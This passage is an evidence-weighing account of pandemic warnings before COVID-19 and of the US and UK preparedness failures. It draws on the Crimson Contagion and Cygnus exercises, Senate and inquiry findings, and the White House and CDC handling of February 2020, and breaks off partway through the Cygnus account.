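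American intelligence analysts gave similar warnings. In November 2008 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for the US government, published *Global Trends 2025*. It described a new, highly transmissible respiratory illness that would probably start in a crowded area where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. Local authorities would be slow to identify it, and travellers with mild or no symptoms would carry it abroad. The Council considered bird flu the most likely cause but also named the SARS coronavirus as a candidate. This scenario accurately described early 2020, except for its worst case of tens of millions of American deaths. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the country was still vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak.

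Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates reached a far larger audience with a TED talk in spring 2015. He said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a very infectious virus rather than a war. Ebola had been containable partly because its victims were too sick to travel once they became infectious. He warned that the next virus might spread through people who felt well enough to board a plane, and showed a simulation in which an airborne virus like the 1918 flu killed more than 30 million people.

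None of these warnings included probabilities. *Pandemics* (Madhav and colleagues, 2017), a chapter in a World Bank reference work on health, estimated some for flu with a method that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A computer simulates a very large number of pandemics day by day, varying where each begins, how easily the virus spreads and how deadly it is, with likelier values weighted more heavily. Counting how often the simulated death toll passes a given level gives the chance of a pandemic at least that bad starting in any one year. That chance was about 3% for a flu pandemic with a death rate like that of 2009 or worse, 1% for one that killed nearly 6 million people or more, and under 0.02% for one as deadly as the 1918 pandemic.

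Madhav and colleagues rated coronaviruses a smaller danger because they often need closer and longer contact to spread, which was a fair reading of SARS. Madhav's group later simulated respiratory pandemics more broadly for *Global health 2050*, a report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The group estimated the yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%.

In February 2018 WHO's advisers revised a list of diseases that urgently needed research because no good drugs or vaccines existed. The list, reproduced by PreventionWeb, included SARS and MERS and, for the first time, "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Fauci told CNN in 2018 that more often than not we are hit by something nobody anticipated.

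Three months later, Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018), also from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described what such a pathogen would be like in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*. The team interviewed more than 120 specialists and concluded that the most likely natural cause of a global catastrophe was an RNA virus that spreads through the air. It would be new to the human immune system, and people would pass it on before they had symptoms or while only mildly ill. It would not need to kill a large share of its victims, since the 1918 flu killed only about 2.5%. Almost all the specialists ranked influenza A first, but the team also listed coronaviruses among the virus families most likely to cause the next disaster, and complained that nobody tracked them as systematically as flu.

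| Warning | Pathogen | Speed | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterholm, 2005 | Flu, perhaps H5N1 | Trade and travel stop before a vaccine exists | Certain in the end | None |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Bird flu likeliest, SARS coronavirus possible | Silent spread by travellers | None | A scenario for some time before 2025 |
| Gates, 2015 | An airborne virus, modelled on 1918 flu | Worldwide within months | Likelier than war to kill ten million | Next few decades |
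| Madhav and colleagues, 2017 | Flu, with coronaviruses rated lower | Varied between simulations | 1% a year for nearly 6 million deaths or more | None |
| WHO, 2018 | Unknown, with SARS and MERS also listed | None | None | None |
| Adalja and colleagues, 2018 | Flu first, coronaviruses on the list | Spread before symptoms | None | None |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | Any respiratory pathogen, flu as the example | Any place within 36 hours | "Growing" | None |

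The warnings were most accurate about speed. Most described a virus that would spread faster than the authorities could respond, as SARS-CoV-2 did. Their weakest point was timing, as their writers knew. CIDRAP (2005) summarised a *Foreign Affairs* article in which the journalist Laurie Garrett cited the swine flu scare of 1976 as a reason not to predict dates.

A warning that something will happen one day can never be proved wrong, so it is hard to credit its author with foresight. Madhav's figures are more useful because they can be wrong. At 1% a year, the chance of a flu pandemic killing nearly 6 million people between 2005 and 2019 was only about 14%, so the absence of one by 2015 was almost no evidence that the alarmists had been mistaken.

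The case for preparing did not depend on knowing when a pandemic would come. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated that flu pandemics kill 720,000 people a year on average, counting the years without one. Madhav's team estimated a little over 230,000, or more than 520,000 with indirect deaths, so the figures were rough. Fan and colleagues valued the yearly loss, including lives, at about $500 billion. The Board's figure of $1 to $2 per person a year comes to between $8 billion and $15 billion worldwide. Even if the loss estimate were ten times too high, the spending would be worth it, provided that it bought real protection.

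### "Nobody foresaw it"

Published warnings from 2005 to 2019 contradict President Donald Trump's statement in March 2020 that nobody had known there would be a pandemic of such proportions.

A more careful version of the claim, and one with good evidence behind it, is that planners foresaw a flu pandemic and were caught out by a coronavirus. At the launch of *A World at Risk*, the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that pandemic flu was what kept him awake at night, according to WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019). One of the Board's measures of progress was a timetable for a universal flu vaccine. Nuzzo and colleagues went through dozens of official preparedness reviews and found few if any that looked at respiratory pandemics other than flu.

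But SARS and MERS, both on WHO's list, were coronavirus diseases. Adalja's team had named coronaviruses, as had the National Intelligence Council a decade earlier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 Annual Report* describes Event 201, an October 2019 exercise in which officials and business leaders worked through an imaginary pandemic of a new coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus killed 65 million people.

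The reply is strong but incomplete, because listing coronaviruses among seven dangerous virus families is not much of a prediction. The table of these families in Nuzzo's paper shows what experts had missed. Under flu, it lists contagiousness during the incubation period. Under coronaviruses, with MERS and SARS as the examples, it lists animal origin, spread between people, high mortality and the lack of drugs and vaccines, but not silent spread. Elsewhere, the paper mentions that coronaviruses that cause colds spread through people who are barely ill. Specialists had described a dangerous coronavirus and a virus that spreads before symptoms, but few had considered the two together. Several American experts admitted to the same mistake a year later.

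That helps to excuse a misjudgement made in January 2020, but does much less to excuse shortages of masks, ventilators and laboratory capacity, since a flu pandemic would have required them too. Nor could anyone tell from the warnings whether the pneumonia in Wuhan was the event they described. They justified having test makers on call but gave little reason to be sure about any single outbreak.

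### Why the Global Health Security Index misled

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American security charity) and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. South Korea came ninth, New Zealand 35th and China 51st, and Taiwan had no score. The average was 40.2, and the index's main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared. But on 26 February 2020 Trump held up the ranking at a White House press conference as a reason for calm.

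The two top-ranked countries then did badly. WHO estimated that both had more than 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, while New Zealand had none. One reason the ranking did not predict this is that the researchers scored the laws, plans, laboratories and other resources that public documents showed a country had, but could not score whether its leaders would use them quickly. The overall score also averaged many subjects, some with little bearing on a fast-spreading respiratory virus, so it could hide weaknesses that mattered. For example, the United States ranked 175th for access to health care and still came first overall.

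A third reason came from a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. This is a correlation, and trusting countries differ from others in many ways, but it fits South Korea and Taiwan, where people accepted intrusive tracing.

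Some early studies even found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, partly because those countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more fully. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and under-reporting in *BMJ Global Health* and found that better-scoring countries had lower excess mortality, with the United States a conspicuous exception. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to build the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the corrections were needed. The index seems to separate countries with working health systems from those without, but to be of little use in predicting which rich countries will act in time. Preparedness money probably buys protection, though less reliably than the calculations in the previous section assume.

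### What the Board has said since

In September 2020, with its first deadline due, the Board published *A World in Disorder*. It wrote that the world had never before been so clearly forewarned of a devastating pandemic, and it blamed the failure mainly on political leaders. Its tone has changed little since. VaccineNation quotes the 2023 report, *A Fragile State of Preparedness*, as calling the world's capacity to deal with a new threat "inadequate". In its October 2025 report, the Board called for a "paradigm shift" and a system to track pandemic risk as it changes, according to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*.

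The latest report appeared on 18 May 2026. In a news release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Board said the world is "not safer from pandemics" than it was a decade ago. It argued that new programmes had helped, but that political division, ecological damage, more travel and falling aid had cancelled the gains. The release's strongest evidence is that vaccines for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, reached the affected low-income countries almost two years after that outbreak began, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. This is better evidence of unequal access than of the broader claim about safety, since several countries can now design and make a vaccine far faster than in 2019.

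The Board, whose mandate ends this year, asked governments to finish the WHO Pandemic Agreement, fund both preparedness and the first days of a response, and create a permanent independent body to monitor pandemic risk.

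## The United States: from the Crimson Contagion exercise to the CDC briefing of 25 February 2020

In August 2019, a month before the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of a severe pandemic in *A World at Risk*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) simulated one in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The exercise showed that the federal government lacked the money, supplies and clear chain of command it would need to respond. The government still lacked them seven months later, when the country was in a severe pandemic.

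In Washington before March 2020, some people who heard warnings of a pandemic did not believe them, nobody passed some warnings to those who could act, and some officials believed the warnings but still did not find the money. The records are good enough to tell these failures apart at most points.

The fullest account is *Historically Unprepared* (2022), by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. It covers the early response of a Republican administration and draws on more than 90 interviews and briefings and 70,000 pages of documents. Most witnesses spoke in 2021 or 2022 and had reputations to defend, so the emails and budget figures from the time are better evidence than their recollections. The staff also blamed earlier administrations and Congress for years of neglect. The conservative Heritage Foundation also published a harsh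 verdict, Moffit's *Federal Government's Long, Shameful Record of Failures in Battling COVID-19* (2022). *The federal government's coronavirus response* (2020), a timeline from the more centrist Brookings Institution, blames "massive failures of judgment and inaction" in the first three months of 2020.

### The exercise of August 2019

Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response at HHS, directed Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), HHS's official account of what worked and what failed, lists participants from 12 states, 87 hospitals, 74 local health bodies, 15 Native American tribes, more than 100 private organisations, 19 federal agencies and the White House National Security Council. The government had never held a larger exercise for pandemic flu.

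In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home, and the virus spreads from person to person around the world. American doctors first detect it in Chicago. The vaccine in the national stockpile does not match the strain, though it can serve as a priming first dose. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans by November 2022.

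The four-day Crimson Contagion exercise began 47 days after the first fictional American case. By that point in the scenario, HHS had declared an emergency, WHO had declared a pandemic, and forecasters put the chance of a very severe one at 90%. The exercise therefore tested how agencies would work together once they were convinced of the danger, but not how officials decide whether a distant outbreak is serious. In 2020 the United States wasted the weeks in which officials had to make that decision. The 47th day after the first confirmed American case of COVID-19 was 8 March, eight days before the White House asked the whole country to avoid gatherings and stay apart.

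HHS found that it lacked workable authority to lead the response. A 2016 presidential directive allowed it to lead in a pandemic but gave it no power to assign tasks to other departments or pay them, while a 2003 directive put the secretary of homeland security in charge of domestic emergencies. Some players thought that HHS led everything, and others thought that it led only the medical side while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally handles hurricanes and floods, ran the rest. States did not know whom to ask for supplies. Players were also unsure how the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies produce what it needed.

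It was also unclear where the money would come from. FEMA has a large Disaster Relief Fund, but it can spend from it only after the president declares an emergency or a major disaster, and the legal definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics. Without that fund, HHS would have to ask Congress for a special appropriation, which can take two months or more to arrive. Making vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS concluded that in a pandemic this severe it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as scientists identified the virus. Every week of delay would put off the vaccine while other countries bought up the masks and drugs. The department recommended that Congress and the White House budget office consider setting aside $10 billion in advance.

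The United States also could not make enough vaccine, drugs, masks, needles or syringes for a pandemic, and in some cases lacked the raw materials. Imports would not make up the shortage, because other countries would want the same goods at the same time.

Most of this came true within months. Leadership of the response passed from HHS to Vice President Mike Pence on 26 February and to FEMA on 19 March, although no plan had called for FEMA to lead in a pandemic. States competed for masks. The players were too pessimistic about the law, however. They had thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely, but President Trump made one on 13 March, which opened the Disaster Relief Fund.

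Knauer, a legal scholar, argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that the government already had a robust pandemic policy and chose not to follow it. She contrasts this with Trump's claim that "no one could have predicted something like this". She is right to reject the claim, but the Crimson Contagion exercise counts against her praise of the policy, because officials who tried in good faith to follow the plans could not work out who was in charge.

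### What became of the findings

Kadlec signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019, three weeks before the first notices from Wuhan, and the final report is dated January 2020. HHS restricted it to people with a need to know and released it in full only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. Several officials told the Senate committee that the findings had come too late to use. Rick Bright, who ran the HHS agency that funds vaccine and drug development, disagreed, saying that early drafts had circulated and that many people "still chose to ignore it or failed to implement what was learned." Bright had filed a complaint against the department in 2020, so he was not a neutral witness. Both accounts can be true, since nobody could have built mask factories between August and January, but HHS could have prepared a request for $10 billion.

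The findings were also not new. In a December 2017 memorandum, a defence health official warned the budget office's associate director for national security of likely shortages of protective equipment and "an alarming shortage of vaccines and even syringes". That month the agencies agreed at a White House meeting to review the two conflicting directives, but neither had changed when the Senate staff finished their work five years later. A background paper for a 2018 exercise for senior officials listed a "significant lack" of respirators and masks for health workers.

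The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the non-partisan auditor that works for Congress, examined why such findings kept recurring. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which several federal agencies rehearsed a biological emergency. The auditors read 19 after-action reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found more than 500 findings in them. But the agencies did not routinely compare their results, so nobody was responsible for noticing when the same weakness turned up again. The agencies believed the warnings, but the government had no regular way to turn them into decisions.

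### Grants, emergency funds and masks

After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government began paying hospitals and health departments to prepare for emergencies. Funding was highest in the first few years.

| Source of money | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for hospital preparedness | $518 million in 2003 and 2004 | About $255 million a year from 2014 to 2017 |
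| Grants to state and local health departments | $872 million in 2005 | $633 million to $660 million a year from 2011 to 2017 |
| Both of these plus CDC's grants for laboratories and disease tracking | About $1.4 billion in 2003 | About $1 billion in 2017 |
| Public Health Emergency Fund | $30 million when it began in the 1980s | $56,508 on 1 January 2020 |
| Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | Did not exist until 2019 | $105 million on 1 January 2020 |

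The Senate committee's grant figures, which came from congressional researchers and auditors, were not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by about a third between 2003 and 2017, so the three grant programmes together lost nearly half their value. Congress did add large sums after H1N1, Ebola and Zika, but health departments hired people with that money and laid them off when it ran out, a pattern the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board criticised as a "cycle of panic and neglect". Local departments employed more than 184,000 people before the recession of 2008 and about 153,000 in later estimates.

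The two funds in the last rows of the table mattered most in January 2020, because HHS could spend them at once. Congress had put nothing into the older fund since 1999, and the newer one held about 1% of the $10 billion that HHS had just said it would need.

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, had the same problem. It gave out masks and other protective equipment during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and never replaced them. In 2015 CDC estimated that a flu pandemic would require 1.7 billion to 3.5 billion respirators, the close-fitting masks known as N95s, or 7.3 billion in the worst case. In January 2020 the stockpile held 12.5 million, less than 1% of the lowest estimate, and many of them had expired.

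Greg Burel, who directed the stockpile until that month, told the committee that it had never received enough money for its mission. A contractor who managed its warehouses added that purchases had shifted from masks to expensive drugs. But GAO found that in most years since 2009, Congress had given the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested. HHS officials said their requests did not always reflect the stockpile's needs, because it competed for money with the rest of the department and with the president's priorities.

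Officials believed the warning about masks but did not fund the purchases. They mostly made that decision out of public view, under presidents of both parties, before any request reached Congress. The stockpile also had to hold treatments for anthrax, smallpox and nerve gas, and masks bought in 2012 would probably have expired unused, so cutting them from the budget would have looked prudent until 2020.

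### "Don't think 2003, think 1918"

In late January 2020 Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, who spoke Chinese and had worked in China as a reporter, began to call contacts there. Pottinger told the Senate committee that Chinese scientists said the virus was spreading out of control far beyond Wuhan, including in Guangdong in the south, and that about half of the cases had no symptoms. When he asked one source whether it would be as bad as SARS in 2003, the source replied, "Don't think 2003, think 1918".

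Pottinger passed this warning to his superior, Robert O'Brien, who arranged almost at once for him to brief the president. Pottinger then went to a White House meeting with Anthony Fauci and Robert Redfield, the director of CDC. By his account, the health officials were "quite skeptical" that so much silent spread was possible, because no respiratory disease had behaved that way. In a study of health workers infected with SARS, about 13% had no symptoms.

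Their doubts were reasonable for January. Pottinger had no medical training, and he was relaying what a few people had told him privately, which contradicted WHO's public statements. The comparison with 1918 was also too pessimistic, since COVID-19 killed about a tenth as large a share of humanity as that flu did. But it was a far better guide to policy than the comparison with SARS. Health officials can stop a disease like SARS by isolating the sick, but when a disease spreads silently they must limit contact among the healthy. Checking whether half of all infections might be silent would also have taken little effort. Officials could have begun to test people without symptoms or a history of travel, at least in a few cities.

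Pottinger also asked the president to restrict travel from China. He recalled resistance from health, defence and economic officials, whom Trump overruled on 31 January. This decision is central to the administration's account of these weeks, in which China hid the outbreak and refused American offers of help, and the president acted against the advice of his own experts. Much of this is accurate. Alex Azar, the secretary of health, told the committee that China did not acknowledge his offer of a team until 29 January and that American scientists arrived, as part of a WHO mission, only in mid-February. Pottinger said every health official on the White House task force later agreed that the restrictions had slowed the virus.

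But a delay is useful only if a government prepares during it. CDC wrote in an internal document on 31 January that the travel measures might not prevent widespread transmission in the United States and were meant to gain time. Anne Schuchat, then CDC's second in command, told the committee that much of that time went to dealing with cruise ships and bringing Americans home. Pottinger spent February arguing for restrictions on travel from Europe and got them on 11 March. He learned that month that travellers from Europe had started most of the American outbreaks.

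Pottinger's experience is relevant to a dispute over the White House's pandemic office. Barack Obama's administration had set up a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and Timothy Ziemer, the head of the global health directorate, left the government. Beth Cameron, who had run the office, wrote in the *Washington Post* on 13 March 2020 that closing it had contributed to the slow response. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the work and much of the staff had continued and that the merger had made the council more efficient.

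They agreed on what had happened but not on whether it mattered. The events of January suggest that the council did not need the old office to pick up the warning or get it to the president, since Pottinger did both within days. But he lacked the standing to persuade the doctors. A senior health specialist in the White House might have been harder to dismiss, and would have had no other job in February. Luciana Borio, formerly the council's director for medical and biodefence preparedness, told the committee that the outbreak "playbook" left by Obama's staff, which covered new coronaviruses, could not replace "deep expertise and leadership". Her point modestly supports Cameron's side, though she had worked in the field she was defending.

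### Carter Mecher's emails

Meanwhile, a group of doctors and officials were exchanging emails under the name "Red Dawn". Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer of the Department of Homeland Security, started the chain in mid-January, and Kadlec was on it. The most persistent writer was Carter Mecher, a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs. He worked from WHO's daily reports, CDC's figures and news from China, and had no access to secret information.

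On 2 February Mecher pointed out that both cases and deaths in China had grown about a hundredfold in two weeks. He doubted that hospital managers understood what exponential growth would mean for them. That growth implies a doubling time of just over two days, which is probably faster than the virus was spreading. Some of the increase must have come from Chinese laboratories testing more people, and Mecher called the data incomplete. Even at half that speed, American hospitals would have had only weeks to prepare.

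The next day Mecher argued for acting before the evidence was complete. If people without symptoms could infect others, isolating the sick would not be enough, and cities would also need non-pharmaceutical measures, such as closing schools and limiting gatherings. Officials normally wait until they know that a disease is severe enough to justify them. Mecher proposed to assume that this one was, and to "back off" if the fears proved unfounded. He thought waiting for proof was riskier, because the measures work only early. He compared them to a fire extinguisher, which can put out a burning pan but is useless once half the house is alight.

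The argument rests on two claims, that the measures work much better early and that officials can reverse them with little harm. Mecher had evidence for the first. During the 1918 flu, St Louis imposed restrictions two days after its first reported cases, and Philadelphia waited about two weeks longer. St Louis had less than half Philadelphia's death rate from flu and pneumonia. Two cities are weak evidence, but one of Mecher's correspondents, Richard Hatchett, had led a study of American cities in 1918 that also supported the claim. The second claim was weaker. Mecher admitted that the measures would have to start while "the sky is blue", when they would be hardest to explain, and he said little in these messages about the harm a needless closure would do.

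On 9 February Mecher sent Kadlec and Caneva slides comparing the new virus with SARS and the 2009 H1N1 flu. He wrote that the virus looked "even more transmissible than H1N1 and far more deadly", and that it moved much faster than SARS but killed a smaller share of the people it infected. All of this proved correct. He had already estimated that the United States was a couple of weeks behind China as a whole and about a month behind Wuhan.

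Kadlec believed him. He called the slides "really helpful and scary too", asked where the data came from and said he wanted to show them to Redfield and Fauci. The emails do not show what happened next. On 12 February HHS gave the White House a presentation on how much data it would need before moving from containment (keeping the virus out) to mitigation (slowing its spread at home). On 14 February FEMA drew up possible triggers for the change, but neither the presentation nor the triggers led to action.

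The government was also waiting for data that it had no means of collecting. CDC's first test kits were faulty, and its rules limited testing mainly to people who had been to China or had met a confirmed patient. By 29 February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, while South Korea could test more than 10,000 a day. With so little testing, the lack of known cases in American cities was almost no evidence that the virus was absent. Officials nonetheless told the public throughout February that the risk was low.

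Even people who received the warning seem to have missed part of it. On 3 February Mecher wrote to Kadlec and others that there was evidence of people without symptoms infecting others. When Kadlec received another such report on 23 February, he replied "Is this true?!" and saw at once that it left a large gap in the screening of travellers. He later said that the task force had not known of it when he led a practice session at the White House on 20 February. Yet Pottinger had described it to Redfield and Fauci at the White House three weeks before that session. Nobody appears to have concealed anything. The claim reached the right people several times as a rumour or an aside, but they took it in only when scientific evidence had accumulated.

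By about that time the officials had changed their minds. Azar said that after the practice session the task force judged that the virus would probably spread in more than one American community, and decided to recommend mitigation. Redfield said CDC realised this in the last week of February.

### A request for a quarter of the sum

Azar told the Senate committee that in early February he notified the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, that the government would need a large special appropriation for vaccines, tests, drugs and masks. On 24 February the office asked Congress for $2.5 billion, only $1.25 billion of it new money, although HHS had estimated after Crimson Contagion that it would need more than $10 billion immediately. The budget office wrote that "no agency has been inhibited in response efforts due to resources or authorities."

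Kadlec gave a different account, saying that his office signed no contracts for protective equipment in January or February because it had no money for them. Bright recalled that the budget office released funds to his agency a little at a time. White House officials remembered no such obstruction. Pottinger said that nobody had asked to raise a complaint about money with senior staff. Joe Grogan, Trump's domestic policy adviser, said that agencies always wanted more and that the budget office's job was to ask whether they could first move money they already had. He could not recall a meeting in which the budget office had turned down a health agency.

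The committee asked the budget office for its records of agency requests in those two months but received only information that was already public, so the dispute remains unresolved. Both sides may be describing those weeks honestly, because an agency that expects a refusal often does not make a formal request, and senior officials then have no refusal to remember. Robert Johnson, one of Bright's senior colleagues, was sure that there had not been enough money but doubted that anyone could say how much difference earlier money would have made.

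The delay had visible effects on the supply of masks, at least. In early February the State Department shipped 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China on planes that were going to collect Americans. On 8 February the Department of Homeland Security circulated a report that 96% of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. In mid-February HHS nevertheless wrote in an internal assessment that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains". The shortage report either had not reached the HHS staff who wrote this or had not persuaded them. An American mask maker had been offering since January to increase production, but HHS did not take up the offer.

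Congress passed an appropriation of $8.3 billion on 5 March, more than six times the new money the administration had requested. HHS signed its first large contracts for respirators on 21 March, ordering 598 million respirators from five manufacturers. Less than 2% of them arrived during May. By then the stockpile had already given the states everything it held for them.

### The briefing and its aftermath

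On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who directed the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters in a telephone briefing that the virus would spread in the United States. "It's not so much a question of if this will happen anymore", she said, but of when, and how many people would become severely ill. She asked Americans to prepare for significant disruption to their daily lives and said she had told her children the same that morning.

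Messonnier said in public roughly what the task force had concluded in private. Italy had sealed off towns in its north two days earlier. Former officials interviewed by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said nothing in the briefing was inaccurate. The day after the briefing, CDC confirmed a possible case of community spread, in a patient with no known link to travel, and by the end of the month the country had reported its first death. Genetic evidence later suggested that the virus had been circulating in the Seattle area for about five weeks by then.

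The S&P 500 stock index fell 3% on the day of the briefing. Many people linked the fall to Messonnier, but the index had also dropped more than 3% the day before, after the news from Italy. It lost more than 11% over the week, its worst week since the 2008 financial crisis. Investors had much other evidence by then, so her words can explain only part of the decline.

Other officials contradicted her within hours. Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that the government had contained the virus and called the barrier "pretty close to airtight". Trump returned from a visit to India and held a press conference on the evening of 26 February, where he played down the idea that the spread was inevitable and announced that Pence would lead the task force. Azar, Redfield and Kadlec learned of the appointment only shortly before the public did.

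From then on, CDC needed White House approval for its briefings, interviews and published guidance. Olivia Troye, one of Pence's advisers, told the committee that the White House wanted "full control of the messaging" and that Pence's communications director had "locked down" public statements. Messonnier remembered "consternation" about what CDC had said and how it had said it. Schuchat spoke of an "avoid bad news bias" among senior officials. Troye was somewhat kinder, saying that the staff were looking for a way to inform people without alarming them. Trump shared this worry about causing alarm, as did many commentators outside government.

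There is a reasonable case for a single source of public information in an emergency, and for a president's staff to want to hear a forecast like Messonnier's before investors do. From the middle of March the White House held its own briefings almost every day, where Fauci and other scientists spoke. But the approval rule delayed practical advice as well as forecasts, including guidance on how hospitals should wash gowns, which was held up for weeks.

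The rule also took away CDC's own channel to the public. The agency had led in explaining earlier outbreaks to the public, and it asked repeatedly to resume its briefings. The White House did not allow it to hold any from 10 March to 11 June 2020, while more than 100,000 Americans died. HHS told the committee that its press office tried several times to get approval and by early April had "stopped asking" for a while.

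## The United Kingdom: from Exercise Cygnus to the lost month of February 2020

British officials had put a pandemic at the top of their list of dangers years before COVID-19. They wrote a strategy for it in 2011 and rehearsed it in 2016, and in 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the country second in the world for readiness. But the government's plans were for a flu whose spread nobody could stop, and ministers who trusted those plans saw little reason to hurry in February 2020.

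Much of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry that can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett 2024), that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". Like the US Senate staff, she had hindsight and heard many witnesses who were defending their reputations.

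### Two worst cases

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, keeps a confidential assessment of the emergencies that might strike the country and publishes a shorter version. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they find plausible. They score its likelihood and impact, and other departments plan for it. Pandemic flu had the highest impact score of any natural hazard.

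The 2019 assessment contained two scenarios for a new infectious disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* gives the figures for both, and the last row shows the actual figures for COVID-19.

| Disease | People infected or ill | Deaths in the UK | Measures against spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu (2019 scenario) | 32.8 million, half the population | 820,000 | None included |
| Another new infection (2019 scenario) | 2,000 | 200 | Contact tracing, which succeeds |
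| COVID-19 | More than 90% of the population in the end | 225,668 by June 2023 (official count) | Lockdowns, then vaccines |

The two scenarios differ by a factor of about 4,000, and officials wrote no scenario in between. They left countermeasures out of the flu scenario because they could not predict how well any would work against an unknown virus. They based the other scenario on SARS, which hospitals had been able to contain. Nobody described a disease that spread as widely as flu but might be slowed by testing people and tracing their contacts.

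British planners assumed that half the population would fall ill whatever the government did, so they prepared antiviral drugs, mortuary space and emergency laws. The Department of Health wrote in its 2011 strategy that trying to halt a new flu virus would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". It wanted healthy people to carry on with normal life as far as possible. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary in 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this approach was a failure of "doctrine", and Jeremy Hunt, who had held the post from 2012 to 2018, agreed.

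The doctrine was defensible for flu, but it was a mistake to plan for every pandemic as if it would be flu. Flu passes from one person to the next within about three days, often before the first has symptoms, so contact tracers can rarely keep up. Chris Whitty, the government's chief medical adviser in England, only "half" agreed with Hancock, because a country also needs a plan for when everything else has failed.

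Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the system. She said no government could plan for everything and that her staff could not have handled many pandemic scenarios. Some witnesses went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because, after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, even at pandemic scale. Hammond's argument is a fair answer to a demand for dozens of scenarios, but planning for one more would have made a large difference.

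Officials had not finished planning even for the smaller scenario. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the Department of Health had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had existed. The only specific plans she saw were interim documents from two public health agencies, one from 2003 and the other from 2014.

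Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, complained in 2013 and twice in 2014 that prevention was being neglected. He told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment called it "admirable" to support decisions about prevention, but worried that it would make the document less agile.

Because Britain had neglected prevention, nobody had studied what it would cost either. British output fell by a quarter between February and April 2020, and in 2022 a government board admitted that the risk assessments had never covered the harm that measures such as lockdown might do. Without studying that harm in advance, a government cannot tell whether a lockdown is an overreaction.

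### Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 Public Health England, the national public health agency, held Exercise Alice, a one-day discussion of a hypothetical large MERS outbreak in England. The Department of Health had requested it after South Korea's 2015 outbreak. Participants asked whether hospitals had enough protective equipment and staff trained to use it, and how to track large numbers of people who might have caught the virus. They agreed on a dozen actions. Among other things, officials were to study South Korea's response, plan how to take samples from people outside hospitals, build a live database of contacts, and compare quarantine with voluntary isolation, including for contacts without symptoms.

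Exercise Alice raised the right questions for 2020. South Korea addressed them with new laws and a fast route for approving tests, but Britain did not develop a testing and tracing system that it could expand. The public learned of the exercise only in 2021, after a doctor obtained the report under freedom of information law.

Exercise Cygnus was much larger. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from government departments, the National Health Service (NHS), local emergency bodies and prisons acted out a flu pandemic that would kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The fictional virus had started in Thailand, and the exercise opened in the pandemic's seventh week, when a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Participants in Cygnus, like those in Crimson Contagion three years later, practised coping with a disease that was already widespread and never had to decide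 whether to try to stop it. Hunt later told the Inquiry that officials had asked him during the exercise to approve emptying the country's intensive care beds so that staff could work elsewhere, and that he had refused.

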